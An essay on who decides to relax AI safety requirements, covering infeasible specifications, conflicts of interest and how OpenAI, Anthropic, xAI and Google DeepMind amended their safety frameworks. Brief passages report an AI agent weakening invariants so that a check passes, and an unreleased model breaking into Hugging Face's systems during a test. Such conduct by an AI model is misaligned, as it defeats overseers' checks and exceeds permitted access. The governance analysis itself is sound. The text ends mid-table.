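# Who should decide which AI safety requirement is relaxed, and how independent they need to be

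## What does it mean to relax an AI safety requirement?

An AI safety requirement is a stated condition that an AI system, or the company developing it, must meet. It may be a maximum failure rate, or a safeguard that must be in place before the public can use a model. Governments write some requirements. Developers write many others and publish them in safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards their models need at each level of capability or risk.

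AI safety requirements sometimes conflict with each other or with a release date. Relaxing a requirement means making it easier to meet, by rewriting it, granting an exception, interpreting it differently or lowering its pass mark. The deciding authority is the person or body whose decision puts the relaxation into effect. For a developer's own requirements, that authority is usually part of the company that built the model and stands to gain or lose from the decision. Other safety-critical industries have faced the same problem and have divided the work of judging and deciding in different ways.

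### When requirements cannot all hold

In a hypothetical example, a developer places a filter in front of a chatbot to catch requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Requirement A is that the filter catches at least 99.9% of hazardous requests. Requirement B is that it wrongly blocks at most 1% of legitimate ones, since doctors and biologists also ask about pathogens. Engineers can make the filter stricter or looser, but no setting meets both requirements. The strict setting that meets A blocks 4% of legitimate requests, and the loose setting that meets B catches only 99.0% of hazardous ones. Out of 10,000 hazardous requests, the strict setting lets 10 through and the loose setting lets 100 through. Out of 10,000 legitimate requests, the strict setting blocks 400 and the loose setting blocks 100.

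A and B together form an infeasible specification, a set of requirements that no available design can satisfy all at once. A better filter might satisfy both next year. Until then, the developer can keep both requirements by not releasing the model. It has to relax one only if it has already decided to release.

Software can find the possible repairs. *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (Bendík, Beneš and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that works on any finite list of constraints, including the requirements for a planned system. It searches for minimal correction sets, which are sets of constraints whose removal makes the rest jointly satisfiable, but where putting back any one member makes them unsatisfiable again. The filter has two minimal correction sets, {A} and {B}. In practice a developer would loosen a requirement instead of dropping it. Loosening A to 99.0% or B to 4%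 would restore feasibility.

In a longer list, some repairs can require dropping more requirements than others. The worked example in Bendík and colleagues' paper has four constraints on two yes-or-no facts: *a* is true, *a* is false, *b* is true, and *a* and *b* are not both true. Dropping "*a* is true" repairs the list on its own. Dropping "*a* is false" repairs it only if one of the two constraints that mention *b* is dropped too. Someone following a rule of dropping as few requirements as possible would therefore always drop "*a* is true", however much it mattered.

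Measuring the size of a repair more finely does not remove the problem. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) considers a self-driving car that must yield to an ambulance, never cross the double yellow line, and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles and other vehicles. In a narrow, partly blocked lane, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies all of these rules. A controller that treats every rule as absolute then finds no solution and stops, which can leave the car in the ambulance's way. The paper's method gives each negotiable rule an allowance, the amount by which the car may fall short of it, and searches for the manoeuvre with the smallest total allowance. Non-negotiable rules get no allowance. Somebody must therefore decide which rules are negotiable, and choose the units for a shortfall, before the calculation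 starts. Even then, more than one manoeuvre generally has the smallest total, because the same shortfall can be assigned to different rules.

The choice of units can change which repair is smaller. In percentage points, it is smaller to relax A and let more hazardous requests through, because A moves by 0.9 (from 99.9% to 99.0%) and B by 3 (from 1% to 4%). Measured by the relative increase in errors, it is smaller to relax B and block more legitimate users, because wrongful blocks become four times as common, whereas relaxing A makes missed hazardous requests ten times as common. Both calculations are correct, but which repair does less damage depends on how often each kind of request arrives and how much harm each missed hazard and wrongful block causes.

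A solver can list ways to relax a requirement, but choosing among them is a value judgement that some person or body has to make. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests how language models handle requests that are impossible as stated. Its tasks can each be repaired with a single edit, but it warns that counting edits doesn't put changes to rent, time and permissions on a common scale. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) scores candidate repairs on several measures and returns a set of them because no single repair is best on every measure. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) tries to remove as few guarantees as possible from a specification that no controller can fulfil, and notes that more than one minimal removal may exist.

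### What a proof is worth

Mathematical proof may seem to remove this discretion. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers can miss a failure that users or attackers later find. It proposes methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

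The resulting guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much weaker it is in reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) likewise describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions". It judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

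No such formula covers a change to the specification, and whoever may edit it determines what the proof guarantees. Suppose the filter's developer cannot prove that one setting meets both A and B, and lowers the threshold in A from 99.9% to 99.0%. The verifier now returns a valid proof for the loose setting. The filter has not changed and the proof is sound, but the filter can let through ten times as many hazardous requests as requirement A originally allowed.

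Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, rather than leaving that power to the developer by default. They count it as an advantage that regulators and the public can challenge a developer's written assumptions. An edit from 99.9% to 99.0% is indeed much easier to spot than a shift in an engineer's unwritten sense of what is good enough, but only if outsiders see each version of the specification. The advantage is also smaller for broad requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and has disputed edge cases, so a formal definition of it already contains many of the choices that people would want to argue about.

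As AI systems get better at writing code and proofs, more of the difficulty lies in writing the specification, according to *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn informal intentions into correct formal statements. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), giving agents a correct specification raised the share of real software issues they resolved from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. Specifications that the agents wrote themselves did not help. A survey of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found that automatic translations from plain language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance.

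An AI agent can relax a requirement itself. *Specula* (2026), on formal models of system code, reports that an agent rewarded for passing a check may weaken the invariants (the conditions that must always hold) until the check passes. Nobody has authorised that change, and a reviewer who looks only at the result will see that the check passed.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on guaranteed safety since 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann no longer expects timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The plan puts more money into tools for producing proofs at scale. Ammann observes that as proofs multiply, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions. Because these reflect choices about acceptable risk, the plan also funds research on how to make those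 choices legitimate to the people they affect.

### Noticing, assessing, deciding and recording

Relaxing a requirement involves four tasks that different people can do, though they often happen in one meeting. Someone notices the conflict, for example an engineer who finds that no setting of the filter passes both tests. Someone assesses whether the 4% and the 99.0% are accurate, which hazardous requests get past the filter, and how long a better filter would take. Someone decides which requirement to relax, and someone records the decision and the reasons for it.

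Noticing, assessing and deciding require different things. Noticing requires being close to the daily work, which outsiders rarely are. Assessing requires expertise and data. In the strict sense, an assessor judges the evidence and makes a recommendation but does not decide. That boundary is easy to cross. For example, an assessor who tells the board about only one of the two repairs has in effect chosen it. Deciding requires legitimate authority to weigh one group's risk against another group's benefit, and knowing about filters does not give someone that authority.

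Established engineering procedures already separate some of these acts. For the assessment, PPI's *Waiver or Deviation System Safety Report (WDSSR)* (1995), an entry in a library of systems-engineering standards, calls for the exact requirement at issue, a technical justification for the exception, a comparison of the potential for mishaps with and without the change, and a written account of the risk. NASA assigns the decision to an "Approving Authority", whoever oversees a requirement and may grant relief from it. NASA's *SWE-121*, a page of the agency's software handbook, adds that where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official representatives, must formally agree to it. It also requires projects to keep the rationale, and cites a project whose staff kept reopening settled technical questions because nobody had recorded the reasons for the original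 decisions.

### The forms a relaxation takes

Rewriting a requirement is the most visible way to relax it, and AI developers have revised their published frameworks. Most other ways leave the published text unchanged. The filter can illustrate eight of them.

| Form | What the developer does to requirement A | What a reader of the published requirement sees |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes 99.9% to 99.0% | A new figure, on comparing versions |
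| Waiver | Releases this model at 99.0% and keeps 99.9% for later ones | Nothing, unless the developer announces the waiver |
| Reinterpretation | Counts a request as hazardous only if it seeks complete instructions | The same figure with a narrower meaning |
| Lower pass mark | Accepts a result of 99.0% as "close enough" to 99.9% | Nothing |
| Easier test | Drops the hardest requests from the test set | Nothing, unless the test set is public |
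| Reclassification | Assigns the model to a lower risk level, where A does not apply | A lower risk rating, if the developer publishes it |
| Postponement | Allows 90 days after release to reach 99.9% | Nothing, unless the text includes the deadline |
| Change after testing | Passes the test at the strict setting, then loosens the filter in the live product | Nothing |

When NASA releases a project from a requirement, it calls the release a "deviation" if the requirement is not yet under formal change control and a "waiver" if it is.

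Changes made after testing are especially easy to miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, lists relaxing a filter threshold among the seemingly modest adjustments that can materially alter the risk of misuse, even when the underlying model stays the same. An audit of the earlier settings then no longer describes the product in use. An engineer may make such a change for ordinary reasons, such as complaints from blocked customers, without thinking of it as a safety decision.

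Correcting a requirement can make it both more accurate and easier to meet, for example when a test contains mislabelled requests or a figure rests on a mistake. But a justified correction can look the same on paper as a merely convenient one, so it matters who decides whether a correction is justified.

### Conflict of interest and the parts of independence

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge a question impartially but stand to gain or lose from the answer. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the standard account in medicine, separates a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients, from secondary interests such as money, promotion or recognition. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate. The conflict is the risk that they will influence a judgment too much, and it exists even if they don't. A safety manager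 who owns company shares can therefore be honest and still have a conflict of interest.

People in that position often ask others to ignore their interests and judge only the decision. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that the people affected often cannot judge the decision, and that those who can may discover a problem only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. The filter decision is one of them, so a small bias could determine the outcome without leaving a visible error.

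The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties compete. Protecting the public from pathogens and answering a doctor's question are both proper duties, so choosing between them would be hard even for someone with nothing at stake. A developer that earns more when its filter blocks fewer customers has a conflict of interest as well. Independence can reduce that conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the choice between the duties easier.

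Independence means freedom from the interests and pressures of those whose work is being judged. It has several parts, and a checker can have some without the others. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies review of the checks on Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent checkers took no part in development and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that an outside organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that an outside organisation controls the budget, so the developer cannot cut off funds for an unwelcome inquiry. One NASA safety office reported directly to the director of its space centre but got part of its money from the Shuttle programme, so it was managerially but not financially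 independent.

For decisions about AI safety requirements, it helps to divide independence further into four parts: reporting line, pay, selection and tenure. The reporting line determines who hears bad news first and who can suppress it. Pay includes salary, bonuses, shares and the prospect of further contracts. A developer that selects its own assessor can choose a lenient one, and if it also controls the assessor's tenure, it can dismiss them after an unwelcome finding. Studies of public bodies use similar categories. For example, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2021) groups its indicators of independence under institutional design, actual autonomy from politics and industry, and financial resources.

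Checkers who are more distant from the developer usually have less access to information. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the farther a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine closeness with independence by proposing that outside evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, that the developer explain any refusal of access, and that the evaluators keep editorial control of the published report. The Shuttle committee used "embedded" differently, to describe checkers who were employed by the developer and reported to the same level of management as the development team. It considered those checkers barely independent.

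The remaining component is the power to stop a release. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator can take unresolved concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the board or another oversight body, or to a government agency. In each case, someone else decides. An assessor can thus have secure pay, full access and freedom to publish, and still be unable to stop the developer from relaxing requirement A. A veto would give the assessor that power, but it would also make the assessor a deciding authority with interests of its own. An official whom the public blames for accidents but never for delays has reason to refuse too often.

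## Who decides at AI developers, and what have they relaxed?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, whether those safeguards work well enough, and whether to change the safety framework that requires them. The companies differ in how clearly they name these people and in who can overrule them.

### The final say at OpenAI

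At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before a major release, the group reads a report on what the model can do and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive or designee can accept whatever risk remains, and can also act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

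The group has little independence from the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Leadership could therefore remove a member who often advised against release by not renewing their term. As with releases, the group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides.

The group also depends on evidence from other staff. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

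The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive. Under the framework, it can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions that strengthened this oversight. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can stop the release of a new product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year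 at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must hold no seat on the company's board.

These conditions give the committee a real veto, but critics doubt that it will use this power. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* noted that in October 2025 the nonprofit and company boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the article that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

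Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the restructuring, was more favourable. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan and read the agreements as letting the nonprofit halt a model's release. A later review (Not For Private Gain, 2026) still ranked the mission-only duty as the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained. But that duty binds directors, and under the framework the chief executive decides on a release first and it reaches the directors only if they choose to review it.

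OpenAI has since added two documents. The first, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), was written to satisfy Californian and European rules, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions. Seven officers or groups, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose changes to the new framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. The second document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so some decisions about a model now come well before its launch.

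### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the decision rules from version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 2025. Staff escalate their findings to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, "who will make the ultimate determination". The officer approves training and release decisions, oversees the policy and receives anonymous reports of non-compliance. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member.

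This arrangement combines roles that OpenAI separates. Many companies distinguish a "first line" of managers who take risks from a "second line" of staff who advise and challenge them, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the officer belongs to. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder has the standing to stop a project but also has a large stake in the company's success.

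Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy. A body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Under version 2.2, the trustees received each release decision and its supporting reports before the release, and Anthropic consulted them on changes to the policy. They could not veto releases or policy changes. Their strongest power was indirect, because directors who ignored them could lose their seats.

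Who decides at Google DeepMind is less clear. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 replaced these names with an "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still have this role, but the document no longer shows who would have to agree to relaxing a requirement.

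### How twelve published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues compared these three frameworks with nine others. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management. They took 65 criteria from an earlier proposal based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, sorted them into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and gave each group equal weight. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

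Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scores 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median for governance is 20%. A developer that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, so the low median is not due to a lack of workable examples.

Two criteria bear directly on independence. The first is whether the developer has a dedicated executive risk officer. Nine of the twelve developers score 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, documents such a post. The second is internal audit, in which staff outside the chain of command check whether risk controls work and whether the company follows them. Seven developers score 0%, including OpenAI. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under its "independent internal audit", though it does not make clear whether the auditors examine the risks themselves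 or only the paperwork. Developers do much better at describing how they decide, and nine score at least 50% for setting out who approves a release and on what basis.

The scores measure published promises, so a company with strict private controls but a short document would score badly, while one that ignored its detailed published commitments would score well. The researchers also had to judge how fully each passage met a criterion. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other ratings use wider evidence and reach different results. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index places Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because Google hedges more of its commitments.

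### OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025

Some developers have relaxed their safety requirements by openly amending them, and others by reinterpreting them. In other cases, critics allege a breach, meaning that the company did not follow its written requirements. Companies and their critics often disagree about which of these has happened.

OpenAI openly amended its framework on 15 April 2025. Under the framework, a model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The revision allows OpenAI to lower its own requirement when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the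 change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's filter caught only 90% of hazardous requests, most attackers would go to the rival, and a 99.9% filter at OpenAI would inconvenience legitimate users for little gain in safety. The clause would then let OpenAI lower its figure to 91%, provided it judged the overall risk no greater. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, but has promised to share information showing that it remains ahead of the rival.

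Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions elsewhere. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Meta counts a model as crossing its threshold only if the model would "uniquely" enable an attack. Some researchers fear that developers who judge themselves by comparison with one another will all lower their standards together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company while a careless one carries on.

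OpenAI's third condition, that it stay more protective than the other developer, limits how far developers can lower their protections in response to each other. Two developers that both made this promise could not keep undercutting each other. But if a single developer made no such promise, all the others could lower their protections to just above its level.

OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the day after it published the revision, but the clause did not make that release easier. OpenAI stated at the time that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Other changes in the revision took effect immediately. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through usage policies and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks to those it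 only researches, and gave safety drills a lower priority. A change log at the back lists all these changes. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises on such changes and the leadership decides.

### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic made its next change much closer to the release it affected. Version 2.2 of its policy, which grades safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Those protections include a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

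Version 2.2 narrowed the list of thieves the standard must protect against by excluding "sophisticated insiders", a term that includes employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic recorded the amendment in its change log and treated it as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a large share of the technical staff might have such access, in which case the exclusion would not be minor.

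The amendment may have been realistic, since few companies can stop a determined engineer who works with the protected system every day. But Anthropic could have known that long before May. Without the amendment, it would have had to show that its controls stopped such insiders, delay the release, or release the model in breach of its own policy. The board, which had to approve the amendment, therefore did so when refusing would have hurt the company most.

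### xAI and Google loosen their wording, August and September 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found that the final version dropped a commitment to have outside teams test xAI's safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies with a statement that xAI "may" do so. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

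The final version kept only one firm numerical limit, which barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety policies, alleges that xAI breached this limit a week later by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty is more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

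Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The revision added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers, but Stelling and colleagues found that the wording had become less exact in several places.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | A substantial acceleration, with a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as the example | A substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
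| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One general threshold |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Names specific kinds of help, such as with a self-replicating agent | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Safety case (the structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable) | Google will update it as tests and threats change | Google may update it if monitoring shows a need |
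| Competitors | No provision | Google may justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose |

Removing a number does not necessarily raise a threshold. A model that doubled the pace of AI research would clearly have met the example in version 2.0. Under version 3.0, someone at Google must decide whether doubling is substantial, and an outsider who disagrees has no figure to cite. Stelling and colleagues say that Google may have kept or even tightened its internal practice while simplifying the document. They object that it made these changes without a clear justification, which leaves readers unable to tell whether Google corrected its framework or weakened it.

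### Two disputes in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as High in cybersecurity, a first for its models. Gallagher argues that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself pursues harmful aims. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had intended these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

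The framework's text supports the critics' reading more than OpenAI's. For a model with High cyber capability, the required safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. There OpenAI warns that a model able to get around monitoring could undermine its other protections, and it links this danger to long-range autonomy. A reader could infer that the safeguard is needed only where that danger exists. But a separate table on long-range autonomy lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model with High capability in a tracked category, which again ties the safeguard to the capability rating alone.

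OpenAI's argument would also let it leave a safeguard off indefinitely if the safeguard applies only to autonomous models and nobody can measure autonomy. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports being more cautious in other uncertain cases, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that approach, OpenAI would have assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous and added the safeguards.

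The dispute is therefore about a reinterpretation that the critics consider a breach. OpenAI's leadership had the final say on the release, and Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle what the text meant beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group can decide whether the framework covers a model, but the leadership appoints its members.

Google faced a similar complaint the same month. On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires a new risk evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it. When asked again, the company said it had also run further safety evaluations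 and that these supported the release.

The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible but unproven. If Google did run the additional evaluations before launch, it may have met its commitment to test and failed only to publish the results.

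### Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised that if a model reached a given capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0 openly removed the promise to pause unilaterally, which changed the policy's central requirement. Under the rules of version 2.2, this amendment needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Gallagher does not link the change to the release of any particular model.

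Anthropic defended the change on two grounds. Kaplan told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

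Karnofsky's argument is more interesting than the one about competition because it concerns how a strict rule works when a company applies it to itself. A stricter consequence gives the company more reason to find that the threshold has not been reached. Outsiders can see when the company amends the rule, but rarely when it interprets a test result generously. Anthropic may have made its own assessments more candid by softening the consequence. Alternatively, it could have kept its promise to pause and removed this incentive by giving the assessment to someone with no stake in the result.

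Gallagher cites an earlier warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for enormous training runs will not accept promises that cut their returns. Gallagher also points out that in December 2025, shortly before a Californian law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. The company's detailed promises stayed in its voluntary policy, which it could amend without legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues are less critical of the amendment itself, noting that Anthropic published its reasons at length, unlike other companies that made changes without explanation.

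### OpenAI reaches its own stopping point, August 2026

OpenAI kept a stopping rule in its Preparedness Framework, and one of its models reached the rule's threshold in 2026. Under the rule, if a model has Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical capability.

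On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might be at the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they could meet new security rules, while others that already met them continued. OpenAI said it still had to revise the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and set out safeguards for releasing it.

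Whether OpenAI obeyed the stopping rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. On a generous reading, it complied because it wrote the stricter controls first and resumed only the work that satisfied them. A stricter reading would require the Critical standard to be in the framework before any such model existed, and OpenAI wrote it when it already had a valuable model on hold. The framework supports the generous reading, since it requires only that OpenAI specify the safeguards and does not say where, or who must approve them. The rule did slow OpenAI's research and stop some of it, but the people who wanted to resume worked for the same company that decided which safeguards would be enough.

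### Rules written before the risks were understood

The best reason companies give for revising their frameworks is that they wrote the early versions before they understood the risks. OpenAI gave this reason in April 2025, citing a year of experience with threat models and tests, and there is some evidence for it. Its first framework measured safeguards by repeating capability tests on a model with the safeguards switched on. In its 2025 change log, OpenAI calls that approach "flawed" and replaces it with a closer check of each safeguard. A model that refuses every question in a standard test may still answer an attacker who spends a week rephrasing them, so keeping the old rule just to honor a promise would not have made anyone safer.

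Early rules can also be too weak. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until then OpenAI had monitored the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring this model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

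Developers knew little at the start, which is a good argument for letting frameworks change but a weaker defence of particular changes. It supports OpenAI's new way of testing safeguards, because the company could name the mistake it was correcting. It gives less support to Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, since the risk from trusted employees was familiar long before AI. Google might have replaced its example of a doubling with "historical rates" because of something it learned, but it would have to say what it learned.

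The argument also doesn't settle who should approve a change. A company that has learned something new about a risk can explain it to someone outside the chain of command as easily as to its own chief executive. Stelling and colleagues ask for a smaller step, a public log that gives the reason for each revision. OpenAI has promised such a log for its Frontier Governance Framework but allows itself 30 days after a material update to publish it. OpenAI could therefore relax a requirement for a release and not tell the public why until several weeks after that release.

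## Does a conflict of interest change the judgement?

The history of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's safety frameworks cannot settle whether self-interest changed a decision, because nobody can observe what the companies would have decided with nothing at stake. Other fields offer better evidence. Researchers have compared rating agencies with different sources of income, and other researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories in one Indian state. Simple arithmetic also shows when a developer would gain by choosing the worse repair.

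### Who bears the cost of each repair

Suppose the chatbot filter from the earlier example receives 1,000 hazardous requests and 100,000 legitimate ones in a month. If the developer relaxes requirement A and uses the loose setting, 9 more hazardous requests get through (10 instead of 1). If it relaxes requirement B and uses the strict setting, the filter wrongly blocks 3,000 more legitimate requests (4,000 instead of 1,000). If each wrongful block costs the developer $5 in lost business and costs nobody else anything, relaxing B costs the developer $15,000 a month.

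Let *h* be the average harm, in dollars, from each extra hazardous request. Relaxing A costs 9*h*, so it is cheaper overall than the $15,000 alternative only if *h* is below about $1,667. But a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would pay only 0.9*h*, so it saves money by relaxing A if *h* is below about $16,667. When *h* is between those two figures, relaxing A is cheaper for the developer but more expensive overall.

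| Average harm per extra hazardous request | Full cost of relaxing A | Developer's share of that cost | Cost of relaxing B | Cheaper overall | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | $900 | $15,000 | Relax A | Relax A |
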